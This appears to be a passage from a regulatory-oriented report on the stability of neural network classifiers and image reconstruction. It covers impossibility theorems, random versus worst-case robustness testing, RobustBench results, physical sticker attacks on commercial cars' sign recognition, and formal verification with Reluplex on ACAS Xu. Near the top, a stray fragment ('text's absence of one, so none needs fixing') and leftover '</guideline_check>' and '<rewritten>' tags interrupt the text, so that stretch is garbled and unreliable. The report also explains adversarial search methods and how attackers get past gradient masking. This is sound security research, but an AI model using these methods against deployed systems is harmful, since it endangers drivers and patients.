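The theorem requires the number of data points to exceed a constant times the product above raised to the power 3/2. For ten hidden layers of 100 neurons, a modest network by current standards, that is more than 10³⁰ data points. No such data set exists, and the theorem does not apply to smaller ones. The radius of the region in which the stable network is guaranteed to be right also shrinks with the fourth power of the number of data points, and for a million points it is below 10⁻²⁴. An ordinary image file could not store data with such small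 distances, because each of its values has only 256 levels. A label can therefore switch at most 255 times as one value varies, and a single layer of a few hundred neurons could reproduce every switch. Other constructions might use many pixels at once, but this proof does not include them.

Developers can also choose a larger network when they have more data, and the theorem does not rule out that some larger network is stable. Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić say that their result does not mean that instability is unsolvable.

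The example does show how perfect validation results can hide instability. A network can rely on a feature that predicts the right answer in all the available data but that a tiny change to the input can destroy. A regulator could therefore refuse to accept accuracy as evidence of stability, even if the developer offers a much larger test set.

text's absence of one, so none needs fixing.
</guideline_check>

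<rewritten>
Choosing the right size of network does not guarantee stability either. *The Boundaries of Verifiable Accuracy, Robustness, and Generalisation in Deep Learning* (Bastounis, Gorban and colleagues, 2023) constructs a stable and an unstable network of the same size that both make no errors on the training or test data. The unstable network gives one label to everything inside a cube and the other label to everything outside. The data points of the first class sit on the corners of the cube, so a small random change keeps a point inside only if it moves the point inwards along every coordinate. In ten dimensions, the chance of that is one in 1,024. The stable network uses a slightly larger cube.

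Training based only on errors on the data does not favor the larger cube. The weights of the two networks can also be arbitrarily close. In this example, shrinking all the weights by the same factor brings the networks closer without changing any label, so limits on the weights do not help either. This matters to regulators because a very small update to a model's weights can make a stable model unstable. A developer who wants to reuse the old test results has to show that they still hold.

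Real classifiers seldom resemble the cube, because they usually withstand random noise much better than deliberately chosen perturbations. In the cube, almost any random push changes the label of a corner point, so even a crude noise test would show that the network is unstable.

Bastounis, Gorban and colleagues also prove that a model can be stable at every point tested and unstable at a later one. They write that minimising this risk would require certifying the model on a data set that grows exponentially with the number of inputs. These failures are very rare, however. With 50 inputs and one bad corner, a random data point hits that corner about four times in 10¹⁶. This rate would matter little to a regulator if data points arrived at random, but an attacker who knew the corner could cause the failure every time.

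### Networks that no algorithm can compute

A stable and accurate network may exist even though no training method can produce it. Colbrook, Antun and Hansen (2021), in *Can stable and accurate neural networks be computed?*, proved this for sparse regularisation, the classical approach to image reconstruction. The network's task is to take the measurements y and return the solution of a problem such as

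minimise λ‖x‖₁ + ‖Ax − y‖₂

where λ sets how strongly the method favours simple images. The training algorithm may read the scanner matrix A and the example measurements to as many digits as it likes, though never to infinitely many.

For any whole number K above 2, there is a family of such problems for which accurate networks exist but the following limits apply:

| Accuracy wanted | What training can achieve |
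|---|---|
| K digits | No algorithm succeeds with a probability above 1/2 |
| K − 1 digits | An algorithm exists, but the amount of training data it needs has no upper limit |
| K − 2 digits | An algorithm exists that needs only a fixed, small amount of training data |

A toy problem shows how this can happen. The task is to find x₁ and x₂ that satisfy ax₁ + bx₂ = 1 and make |x₁| + |x₂| as small as possible, where a and b are both close to 1. If a is larger than b, the answer is (1/a, 0). If b is larger, the answer is (0, 1/b). A computer that has read the same digits for both numbers cannot tell which is larger. It also has to stop reading at some point, because a and b may be exactly equal, in which case both answers are correct. It can only guess, and it will guess right half the time. If the right-hand side of the equation is 0.001 instead of 1, the two possible answers are only about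 0.0014 apart, so even the wrong one is accurate to two decimal places, and the difficulty appears only when more digits are required.

Colbrook's lecture slides, *Stable and Accurate Neural Networks*, include a numerical test with 20 unknowns, 19 measurements and 8,000 training examples. On a family of problems built to prevent accuracy in the first digit, the two kinds of network tested had errors of about 0.30 and 0.26. On a family built to prevent accuracy in the sixth digit, the errors were about 0.000003 and 0.0000015. Supplying the data to 30 binary digits instead of 10 made almost no difference.

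The theorem's main limit is that it does not determine which digit is out of reach for a brain scan, because Colbrook and colleagues choose K first and then build a family of problems to match. The digit matters because failure at the first would ruin the image, but no radiologist would notice a failure at the sixth.

The same paper contains a positive result that is more relevant to hospitals. Suppose that the scanner never gives nearly identical measurements for two clearly different images of a simple kind, meaning images that need only a few wavelets at each scale. This condition rules out pairs like the healthy brain and the brain with a small tumour, as long as both images are simple in that sense. Colbrook and colleagues then give an algorithm that builds a network, which they call a FIRENET, with an error of at most a constant times

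δ + e⁻ⁿ

Here the number of layers grows in proportion to n, and δ combines the noise with how far the true image is from being simple. *Can stable and accurate neural networks be computed?* explains that suitably randomised MRI sampling meets the condition with high probability. The guarantee is weaker for anatomy that is not simple, because δ is larger.

Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić prove a related theorem for classifiers. For certain training sets, there is a network that fits the data almost perfectly, but no algorithm can reliably compute even its outputs on the training points. This proof also depends on specially constructed data and on inputs that the computer can read only approximately.

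Given these results, a regulator can ask a developer for evidence about the network actually on sale. It is not enough to argue that a stable network must exist because neural networks can approximate any continuous function. The theorems do not justify refusing to approve AI in general. *Mathematical paradoxes unearth the boundaries of AI* (Colbrook, Antun and Hansen, 2022), a plain-language account, stresses that not all AI is inherently flawed and that the task is to find out where it is reliable.

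### How to measure the stability of a label

Much of this theory needs a measure of how stable the labels are. The Lipschitz constant is unsuitable because the label jumps at the boundary between classes. Separating the classes by a gap gives a finite constant, but its value depends on the numbers assigned to the classes, as Liu and Hansen (2025) note in *Do stable neural networks exist for classification problems?*. If the labels are 0 and 1 and the gap is 0.2, the constant is 5. Changing the second label to 1,000 raises the constant to 5,000, although the task is the same.

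Liu and Hansen use distance instead. For an input x, let h(x) be the distance to the nearest input with a different label. They define class stability as the total of h over all possible inputs:

S(f) = ∫ h(x) dx

Take the inputs between −1 and 1, and label them by their sign. The distance to the boundary is |x|, which is 0.5 on average. Now give the two single points −0.5 and 0.5 the wrong label. The average distance to a different label falls to about 0.19, even though a random input has no chance of hitting either point. Liu and Hansen therefore define a second, measure-based version, which counts a different label only where it fills some volume. With that version the average is 0.5 again. (These averages ignore the ends of the interval.)

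They then prove that stable and accurate networks exist for a very wide class of tasks. The inputs must lie in a bounded region that includes its edges, as images do. For any reasonable classification rule on such a region, there is a network almost as stable as the rule, by the measure-based definition. The network can be chosen to classify any finite list of inputs correctly, provided none lie on the boundary, and to make errors only on a set of inputs with arbitrarily small volume.

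So a developer cannot claim that a stable and accurate classifier is mathematically impossible for a task that has a stable rule. But the theorem doesn't show how to find one, and Liu and Hansen leave open whether an algorithm can find one. The theorem's use of volume is another weakness. Nearly every possible arrangement of pixels looks like static, and photographs fill only a tiny part of the space, so a network could be right on almost all of the volume and wrong on most photographs. An average also hides the worst cases. If half of a hospital's patients are at a distance of 2 from a different diagnosis and half at 0, the average is the same as if everyone were at 1.

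Von Berg and colleagues deal with the problem of volume by averaging over the data that the model will meet. They ask how large a network must be to fit its training data and also be stable. Let p be the number of parameters, m the number of training examples and d the dimension of the data. If a classifier fits the training data clearly better than any classifier of its kind could do on new data, then with high probability its average distance to the boundary is at most about

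constant × √(p/(md))

or a term of order 1/√d, whichever is larger. With about as many parameters as examples, this distance shrinks like 1/√d, so the network is unstable when d is large. Avoiding this takes about md parameters. For a million photographs with 150,528 values each, that is 150 billion. If the photographs really vary in only 50 dimensions, it is 50 million. Since nobody has settled which dimension applies, a regulator cannot turn the formula into a minimum size for networks.

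The result also depends on the concentration assumption from the sphere and on some labels being impossible to predict. Under these assumptions, a network must be large to be stable, but even a very large network may still be unstable.

### Whether accuracy costs stability

In their survey, Bastounis and colleagues describe a trade-off between accuracy and stability as inherent. Among other results, they cite a theorem by Tsipras and colleagues, who constructed data on which any highly accurate classifier must be vulnerable.

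An example with invented figures shows how such data can arise. One measurement agrees with the correct diagnosis in 95% of patients, and small perturbations cannot change it. Another 10,000 measurements are each almost useless alone, averaging +0.04 in sick patients and −0.04 in healthy ones, with independent random variation of about 1. The mean of all 10,000 varies by only 0.01, so a classifier that uses it is right in 99.997% of cases. But lowering each measurement by 0.08, which is tiny compared with its natural variation, makes nearly every sick patient look healthy. A classifier that has to withstand this change must rely on the strong measurement, which limits its accuracy to 95%.

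*Can stable and accurate neural networks be computed?* includes a test of an image-reconstruction network trained on drawn ellipses with added noise. The network was quite stable, but it almost entirely washed out a small detail of a kind missing from its training images.

Other results are evidence against a general trade-off between accuracy and stability. Liu and Hansen prove that a network can match both the accuracy and the stability of the rule it imitates as closely as desired. The larger cube of Bastounis, Gorban and colleagues is as accurate as the smaller one and far more stable. Von Berg and colleagues trained networks of increasing width on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). Every network classified at least 99% of its training images correctly. On CIFAR-10, stability and test accuracy both rose as the networks became wider, and then stability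 levelled off.

This experiment is limited evidence. Accuracy on new CIFAR-10 images was only about 50%, and the wider networks improved it only slightly. A trade-off between accuracy and stability might appear only near the best possible accuracy. To measure stability, the researchers searched for the smallest perturbation that changed each label, but the search could have missed smaller ones. They also expect a limit to how stable an accurate classifier can be, because even the best possible classifier has boundaries at a finite distance from the data, and moving them further away makes some answers wrong.

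Much of the disagreement comes from comparing different tasks. If two classes come within 0.1 of each other, no classifier can be right about both and also stable up to 0.06 around every point, so the task itself forces a trade-off between accuracy and stability. The task also forces one when a scanner does not record the difference between two patients. But people can classify clear photographs accurately and are not affected by invisible changes to them, so when a network is unstable to such changes, the cause is more likely to be the network or its training. The theorems alone cannot settle which case applies to a particular product. A developer who blames a trade-off for instability should therefore be able to show which one does, for example by reporting how much accuracy the product loses when it is trained to be stable against larger perturbations.

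### What a digital computer can guarantee

In *A Computability Approach to Legal Requirements of the EU AI Act* (2024), Boche, Fojtik and colleagues use the theory of computation to ask whether a digital computer could ever provide the guarantees they associate with trustworthy AI. They use the Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer with unlimited time and memory. A real number such as a temperature has infinitely many digits, so the machine receives increasingly accurate approximations.

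The first theorem is that no program can correctly classify every real-valued input if two classes touch. For example, suppose a program must classify 38 °C or more as a fever. If the true temperature is exactly 38, then however many digits the program reads, the temperature could still be slightly below 38, so the program can never safely answer. Another theorem is that for any training algorithm and any fixed number of examples, there is a network whose weights the algorithm cannot recover from examples of that network's behaviour. No single algorithm can exactly reproduce the behaviour of every network either. A close copy may still be possible, and would be good enough for most products.

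Boche and colleagues infer that duties such as transparency and a right to explanation may be impossible to fulfil on digital hardware in some settings. They say that their idea of trustworthiness is strict and that other versions are easier to put into practice. They also report that, under certain circumstances, requiring a system on digital hardware only to recognise when it cannot answer and ask a person is equivalent to requiring it to guarantee correct answers.

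The first theorem has little to do with the peacock example, because that photograph was not on the border between peacocks and scorpions. An ordinary digital thermometer has the same limitation at exactly 38 °C, and people still consider it fit for sale. A regulator could reasonably conclude from the theorem that no one should promise a correct answer for every real-valued input, and that a specification should state how precise the inputs are and what happens close to a boundary.

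Rounding the inputs removes the theoretical obstacle. Boche and colleagues prove that any classification rule on a bounded set of whole numbers is computable, because a program can list the answer for each input. They add that no general algorithm can check whether the rounded problem faithfully represents the original one, so a person has to justify the choice of rounding.

Digital images are already rounded, but there are far too many possible images to list. With 256 levels for each of 150,528 values, the number of possible images has more than 362,000 digits. Even changing each value in a single photograph by at most one brightness level gives up to 3 to the power of 150,528 images, so nobody can establish a model's stability over that range by testing every image.

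## Testing for instability with random and worst-case inputs

Testers can't run a model on every slightly altered version of a photograph, so they have to pick some versions and infer how the model handles the rest. They can imitate ordinary damage such as blur, choose changes at random, or use an algorithm to search for changes that cause a mistake. A model can do well on one of these tests and fail another almost completely.

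| Test | What goes in | What the tester measures | What a pass supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic corruption | Images with blur, fog, sensor noise or similar damage, at set strengths | Accuracy for each kind and strength of damage | The model copes, on average, with those kinds of damage |
| Random perturbation | Copies of each image with random changes up to a stated size | How often the label changes | Random changes of that size rarely alter the label |
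| Worst-case search | Copies that an algorithm has adjusted to cause errors, up to a stated size | The share of images that the model gets right and for which the search finds no error | This particular search found no error |

RobustBench, a public ranking of image classifiers, tests for realistic damage with a collection called CIFAR-10-C. It contains the CIFAR-10 test photographs with 15 kinds of damage, including noise, motion blur, fog and heavy file compression, each at five strengths. ImageNet-C does the same for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. A full test needs 75 times as many runs as an ordinary accuracy test, but still takes little computing power. Software generates the fog, so a carmaker also needs photographs from real fog. The average over all kinds of damage can hide a failure on one of them. A model that scores 90% on fourteen kinds and 20%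 on fog averages 85%, but a car that relies on it would be unsafe in fog.

In a random test, the tester adds random numbers to the pixel values and counts how often the label changes. The added numbers resemble the electrical noise in a camera or scanner.

A worst-case test uses the model's own slopes. The tester needs a loss, which is a number that measures how wrong the model's answer is. Bastounis and colleagues describe the basic search, which goes roughly as follows:

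1. Calculate how fast the loss changes with each input value.
2. Move every value by a small step α in whichever direction raises the loss.
3. Pull back any value that has moved more than ε from the original or has left the range from 0 to 1.
4. Check the label, and return to step 1 if it is still correct.

Steps 1 to 3 fit in one line:

x ← clip(x + α · sign(∇loss(x)))

The fast gradient sign method takes a single step of the full size ε, while projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps. Anyone can confirm an error the search finds by running the model on the altered image, but if the search finds none, a better one might still succeed. The robust accuracy that researchers report from such tests is therefore an upper limit on the true value.

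### Why random noise misses worst-case failures

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, compared the two approaches on the same images. They used a gradient-based search to find a small perturbation that changed the label. For each image where this worked, they drew 2,000 random perturbations, with a maximum Euclidean length of 2, 5 or 10 times that of the perturbation from the search. They counted an image as vulnerable to random noise if even one of the 2,000 changed its label.

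| Test images | Accuracy | Search changes the label | Random, up to 2 times the size | Up to 5 times | Up to 10 times |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.8% | 90.0% | 0.17% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 99.4% | 53.0% | 0.09% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
| German traffic signs | 98.5% | 77.0% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 70.8% | 94.2% | – | – | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 66.5% | 97.1% | – | – | 1.4% |

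The last three columns give shares of the images on which the search succeeded. The first three rows are medians over many small two-class networks, while ResNet50 and VGG19 are standard networks with 1,000 classes. A tester who tried 2,000 random changes on each vulnerable traffic sign, at up to twice the necessary size, would have missed the problem in more than 99% of cases.

Sutton and colleagues explain this with a simple geometric model. Suppose that the boundary between two labels is flat near an image and lies a distance ε away. If the tester draws random changes from a ball of radius δ around the image, the chance that one of them crosses the boundary is at most

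½ (1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2)

where n is the number of input values. To cross, a change must reach at least ε in one particular direction, but a random change spreads its length over all n directions, which is also the source of the √n gap between chosen and random changes. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values. For random changes up to ten times the necessary size, the formula gives at most about one chance in ten million per draw, so 2,000 draws should expose no more than 0.02% of the vulnerable images.

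The experiment exposed about 41%, so either real boundaries curve or the search missed smaller perturbations than the ones it found. Either way, the formula overstates how hard it is to detect instability in real networks with random noise. The table is better evidence for regulators, and it still shows that random tests miss nearly all the vulnerable images when the noise is at most twice the necessary size.

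Sutton and colleagues describe such a classifier as unstable in the deterministic sense but stable in the probabilistic sense. Probabilistic stability may be enough for a device that faces only random sensor noise and no attacker, and in that case a random test is appropriate. A random test cannot replace a search for worst-case inputs when someone might attack the device, or when the disturbances in use follow patterns that random noise does not imitate.

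Training with random noise does not reliably make networks more stable. When Sutton and colleagues added noise to the CIFAR-10 training images, the networks remained about as easy to attack and became much less accurate. Training with noise did help the image-reconstruction networks of Genzel and colleagues. A developer who cites training with noise as a safety measure should therefore show that it works for their product.

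### How many clean tests a claim needs

Random and realistic tests can support a claim about how often a model fails, provided there are enough of them. If a model fails on a fraction p of inputs, the chance that N independent tests all pass is

(1 − p)^N ≈ e^(−pN)

If a model's failure rate is p, the chance that N random tests produce no failures falls to 5% when pN is about 3. So if N tests produce no failures, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/N. With a higher rate, the chance of seeing no failures would have been less than 5%.

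| Claimed failure rate | Clean tests needed | Time at one test per second |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 50 minutes |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 8 hours |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 35 days |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 95 years |

Someone has to collect 3 billion realistic inputs and know the right answer to each, even though a computer can run more than one test per second. At NASA, Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion about conventional programs in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They also found that reliability growth models, which forecast future failures from past ones as engineers fix faults, do not remove the need for excessive testing. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* finds that the levels of reliability anyone can claim on scientific grounds are "relatively modest". The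 arithmetic is the same for a neural network, so testing alone cannot show that one meets a target of one failure per billion flight hours, as in aviation.

The 3/N rule applies only to a run with no failures. A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/N, so the tester needs about 47,000 tests to support a rate of 1 in 10,000. A developer might instead adjust the model and start again, but repeated attempts weaken the evidence. A model that fails once in 10,000 inputs has a 5% chance of passing 30,000 tests. If a developer submits twenty such models, each with its own fresh test, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. An assessor therefore needs to know about the failed attempts as well as the successful one.

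The rule also assumes that the test inputs come from the same source as the inputs in use. Suppose 2% of a car's driving is in fog and the test set contains none. The car could misread every sign in fog, or 1 in 50 overall, and still pass any number of tests. An attacker violates the assumption by choosing the inputs, so a failure rate from random tests does not limit how often an attacker can make the model fail.

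Testers can easily overlook whether their test inputs are independent. A camera that records 30 frames per second produces 30,000 frames in under 17 minutes, but neighbouring frames are almost identical, so they amount to far fewer than 30,000 independent tests. A carmaker would do better to count separate journeys or separate signs.

### Why a failed search is weak evidence

Researchers first reported adversarial examples for deep networks in 2013, and the fast gradient sign method followed about a year later. Many groups then published defences, which often scored well against the search methods used at the time. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher whom Bastounis and colleagues quote, says that defences from leading conferences proved surprisingly easy to overcome.

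Some defences failed because they only hid the gradient. If a developer rounds a model's scores to whole numbers, for example, the gradient becomes zero almost everywhere, so a gradient-based search has no direction to follow. The perturbation that changes the label still exists, and an attacker can find it by removing the rounding, following the gradient of the original scores, and trying the result on the defended model.

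Researchers responded with adaptive attacks, which they tailor to the defence under test. But in 2020, Florian Tramèr and others broke many defences that designers had already tested with their own adaptive attacks. A designer who wants a defence to work may not be the best person to attack it, which is a reason for a regulator to want someone else to search for failures.

Adaptive attacks take a lot of expert time and differ from model to model, so their results are hard to compare. RobustBench instead uses AutoAttack, a fixed set of four searches. One of them, the Square Attack, needs no gradients, so it can catch some models that hide their gradients without being robust. RobustBench also restricts the kinds of models it accepts, and it invites outside researchers to submit adaptive attacks in case designers learn to beat AutoAttack.

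The choice of search method still changes scores. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports results for ImageNet classifiers under 100-step PGD and under AutoAttack, on the same 1,000 images. One classifier scored 48.4% under PGD and 42.4% under AutoAttack, while another scored 46.0% and 43.1%. Their ranking reversed, but the gap under AutoAttack is only seven images, too few to settle which model is better. Both models would have met a 45% robust accuracy requirement under PGD and missed it under AutoAttack.

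Automatic checks can flag some hidden gradients. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that a check in its testing tool detected 11 of 12 set-ups already known to hide them. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate is 64% to 100%.

### What the best models score

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 models on RobustBench with ordinary models (those without adversarial training). The table shows the most robust model in each category. On CIFAR-10, a limit of 8/255 allows each pixel value to change by up to eight brightness steps.

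| Data set and size limit | Accuracy of the most robust model | Its robust accuracy | Accuracy of the best ordinary model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per value | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean length 0.5 | 95.5% | 87.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per value | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per value | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |

The leading CIFAR-10 model misclassifies about a quarter of small pictures from only ten categories when someone searches for perturbations that cause errors. Improvement also looks slow for the effort involved. *Auto-ART* lists a 2021 model at 66.1% accuracy under such attacks, and *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) raised the record to 73.7% with 500 million training samples, most of them synthetic.

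The newest model on the list dates from 2024, and the ranking leaves out at least one better result. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, trained a model with a billion parameters on more than a billion images from the web. It reached 71.0% robust accuracy on ImageNet at 4/255, and 83.9% accuracy on unaltered images. The robust figure comes from 5,000 images, so chance alone could move it by just over one percentage point either way.

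These results bear on the dispute over whether making models more stable reduces their accuracy. Bunzel found that robust models were on average 7.6 points less accurate than ordinary models with the same or a similar design on CIFAR-10, and 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet. That loss matters to anyone choosing among the listed models, although about half of the comparisons across all the data sets rely on a similar design because no figure exists for the exact one. But when Wang, Li and colleagues moved to larger models and far more data, accuracy rose from 73.4% to 83.3% and robust accuracy against PGD rose from 53.0% to 68.2%. At least part of the loss seems to come from training too small a model on too little data.

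### What the tester has to choose

A score of 71% means little without the size limit used in the test. If the limit is tiny, almost any model passes. If every pixel value may move by half of its range, the search can turn any photograph into a plain grey rectangle, and no classifier can pass. RobustBench chose its distance measures because researchers had studied them most, which is sensible for comparing models but does not show whether the measures suit a particular scanner. A manufacturer would have to justify a limit based on the device, for example using the noise in its sensor or how much a file can change before a radiologist notices.

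The distance measure matters as much. Wang, Li and colleagues trained their model only against changes that are small in every pixel value. Its accuracy was 70.4% against changes with a Euclidean length of up to 2. When they limited the sum of the absolute changes to 75, which is enough to switch 75 of the 150,528 values from black to white, its accuracy was only 46.7%. *Auto-ART* reports an average worst-case gap of 23.5 points across distance measures for ten models. A developer who can choose the measure could choose the one with the best score, so a test report should cover several.

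Access to the model's internals determines how strong the search can be. In a white-box test, the tester has the weights and can calculate the slopes directly, while in a black-box test the tester sees only the outputs. Bastounis and colleagues describe two methods for black-box testers, who can either change the inputs slightly and estimate the slopes from the outputs, or build a substitute model, attack that, and hope the same perturbation works on the real one. It often does, but a failed transfer may only mean that the substitute was a poor copy. A laboratory that receives a sealed product can therefore prove instability, but it has a weaker basis for claiming stability than a laboratory with the weights.

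Researchers usually test models, but the EU's AI Act places its robustness duties on whole systems, as Nolte and colleagues point out. A system may include several cameras, software that tracks objects from frame to frame, and a person who can intervene. In *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025) therefore separate checks on the model from checks on the final product. They also argue that the Act calls for continued monitoring rather than a single certificate.

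Even a small update can make a stable model unstable, so the tester has to search for harmful perturbations again on each new version. Rerunning the perturbations that broke the previous version is not enough, because training on those examples may fix those failures but leave others.

### Whether small perturbations matter outside the laboratory

Critics of worst-case tests object that nobody adjusts an image's 150,528 pixel values on a real road. Light, distance and camera noise change the image far more than the perturbation does, and may cancel its effect. They also argue that an attacker who can alter the image file inside a car could probably do more harm in other ways than by making the model misread a sign.

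Physical tests give the objection some support. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested the sign recognition in four car models from the 15 best-selling brands in the United States. The researchers used published methods to make stickers meant to hide a stop sign or a 25 mph sign from the camera. They had no access to the cars' software, so they designed the patterns using public models as substitutes. Of 30 combinations of sign, method, substitute model and car, 28 had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the papers that introduced the methods.

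Wang, Xie and colleagues attribute much of the gap to a memory in the cars' software. Once the system has recognised a sign, it keeps the sign in memory until the car has passed it. A sticker that hides a sign must therefore work at every moment when the system could recognise it. If there are 20 such moments and the sticker has a 90% chance of working at each, independently of the others, it has only a 12% chance of hiding the sign throughout. The same memory helps an attacker who uses a fake sign, because the system needs to recognise it only once. If the fake sign has a 10% chance of being recognised at each of 20 moments, again independently, it has an 88% chance of being recognised at least once. Testing the model alone can therefore overstate the danger from hidden signs and understate the danger from fake ones.

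Other results are reasons not to dismiss the threat. In the same tests, some functions of the commercial systems failed every time, including in one case where the original paper had reported an attack success rate below 20%. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) had shown that printed signs could consistently fool a commercial car in real driving. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites patches on the road surface that made automated lane-centring systems leave their lane before a driver could react. However, it also cites attacks that made a detector miss more than 70% of its targets but had no effect on the car as a whole when tracking, planning and control were running.

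The low success rate on commercial cars comes from a failed black-box search, so it does not prove that the cars are stable. An attacker with access to the actual software might do better. However, when Wang, Xie and colleagues recalculated the success rates of some published attacks to allow for the memory, rates of roughly 50% to 90% fell to 6.6% or less, even for attackers with full access to the model.

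Stickers and road patches are also visible, so they are not small perturbations as the benchmarks define them. They show that patterns found by a search can still work when printed and filmed by a moving camera in changing light. A model's score at 4/255 does not predict how it will respond to stickers and patches, so a carmaker has to test for them separately, on the complete car. The pixel-level test is closer to the real threat where a model reads files directly, such as scans sent over a hospital network, because someone who breaks into the network can change the pixel values without printing anything.

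## Proving that a model is stable around an input

A search that finds no harmful perturbation may have missed one. A proof of stability shows that, for a particular input, no perturbation within a stated size changes the model's answer. Researchers call this verification or certification, and a program that does it is a verifier. A certified radius is a perturbation size below which the answer is proven not to change.

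### Working with ranges

The simplest proofs use interval bounds. The verifier replaces each input value with the range of values it could have after the perturbation, then works out the range of each neuron in turn. To find a neuron's lowest possible value, it takes the low end of every input with a positive weight and the high end of every input with a negative weight. It does the reverse to find the highest value.

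The following network is small enough to check by hand:

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + 1

The answer is class A if y is positive and class B otherwise. At the input (0.5, 0.2), y is 0.3 − 0.7 + 1 = 0.6, so the answer is A. The table shows what happens when each input value may change by up to 0.1 or 0.2.

| | Changes up to 0.1 | Changes up to 0.2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| x₁ | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.3 to 0.7 |
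| x₂ | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0 to 0.4 |
| ReLU(x₁ − x₂) | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.7 |
| ReLU(x₁ + x₂) | 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.3 to 1.1 |
| **y, from interval bounds** | **0.2 to 1.0** | **−0.1 to 1.4** |
| y, true range | 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.2 to 1.0 |

For changes up to 0.1, y stays above zero, which proves that the answer is always A. For changes up to 0.2, the lower bound on y is −0.1, so the proof fails, even though the true minimum is 0.2 and the answer is still always A.

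A method is sound if everything it proves is true, and complete if it can also settle every case, either with a proof or with a perturbation that changes the answer. Interval bounds are sound but incomplete because they are loose, meaning the calculated range is wider than the true one. The value −0.1 cannot occur, because it would require the first ReLU to be 0 and the second to be 1.1 at the same time. The first is 0 only if x₁ is no larger than x₂, but the second reaches 1.1 only at x₁ = 0.7 and x₂ = 0.4.

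In this example, interval bounds can prove stability only for input changes below 0.15, although the network is stable for changes below 0.3. Multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants gives the same conservative limit. Each layer can at most double the largest change, so y can move by at most four times the input change, and moving y by 0.6 would require an input change of at least 0.6/4 = 0.15.

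Better verifiers keep a formula for each neuron instead of two numbers. ReLU(x₁ − x₂) is never less than x₁ − x₂, and x₁ + x₂ is always positive here, so its ReLU leaves it unchanged. Therefore

y ≥ (x₁ − x₂) − (x₁ + x₂) + 1 = 1 − 2x₂ ≥ 0.2

The x₁ terms cancel, and the proof succeeds for changes up to 0.2. This technique is called linear bound propagation. Its bounds can also become too loose in a large network, because the outputs of thousands of neurons may bend within the permitted range, and straight-line formulas fit them less well.

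### Exact solvers and why they are slow

An exact solver looks for an input within the limit that gives the wrong answer, and proves stability by showing that none exists. It relies on the fact that a ReLU neuron is always in one of two states, either passing its value on or returning zero. Once the solver has fixed the state of every neuron, the whole network is a linear formula, which is easy to analyse.

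In the example with changes up to 0.2, only the first neuron can switch state. If it is active, y = 1 − 2x₂, which is at least 0.2. If it is inactive, x₁ is no larger than x₂, so neither can exceed 0.4, and y = 1 − x₁ − x₂ is again at least 0.2. Both cases give class A, which completes the proof.

One undecided neuron gives two cases, and n undecided neurons can give 2ⁿ, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 neurons. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves it quickly in every case.

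Branch-and-bound avoids checking most of the cases. The solver first calculates quick bounds and stops if they settle the question. Otherwise it picks one undecided neuron, splits the problem into two, and calculates new bounds for each half. Fixing one neuron's state narrows the ranges of others and often fixes their states too. Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about 10% of the neurons was often enough to settle the rest.

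Proving stability takes longer for larger perturbations because they leave more neurons undecided. For one input to a 300-neuron network, the Reluplex solver needed 6 seconds to prove stability for changes up to 0.01 and about four hours for changes up to 0.1.

Some verifiers split the input ranges to divide the proof into smaller problems. With five inputs, halving each range gives 32 problems, which is manageable, but a photograph with 150,528 values would give 2^150,528, which is far too many to check.

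### Collision avoidance for unmanned aircraft

Katz and colleagues applied Reluplex to a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid another aircraft. An earlier version stored its advice in a table of more than 2 GB, which was a concern for certified aircraft hardware. Developers replaced the table with 45 small neural networks that together took up less than 3 MB.

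Each network has 300 ReLU neurons and five inputs: the distance and direction to the other aircraft, its heading, and the two speeds. It scores five pieces of advice, which are "clear of conflict" and weak or strong turns to the left or right. The system chooses the advice with the lowest score. It selects one of the 45 networks based on the previous advice and the time until the aircraft are no longer safely separated in height.

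Earlier certification work had included 1.5 million simulated encounters. If the system had passed them all and they resembled real encounters, the results would support a failure rate of about 1 in 500,000. They could not rule out a dangerous input between the simulated ones. Katz and colleagues therefore checked ten properties, each over a whole range of inputs. The table shows seven of them.

| Property | Result | Total time |
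|---|---|---:|
| If the other aircraft is far away and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set value | Proved for 41 networks, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | Proved for 1 network, false for 35 | 23 hours |
| If the other aircraft is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | Both proved for 42 networks | 11 hours |
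| If the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | Proved for the 1 network checked | 5 hours |
| If the aircraft are far apart in height, the advice is never a strong turn | No answer for the 1 network checked | – |
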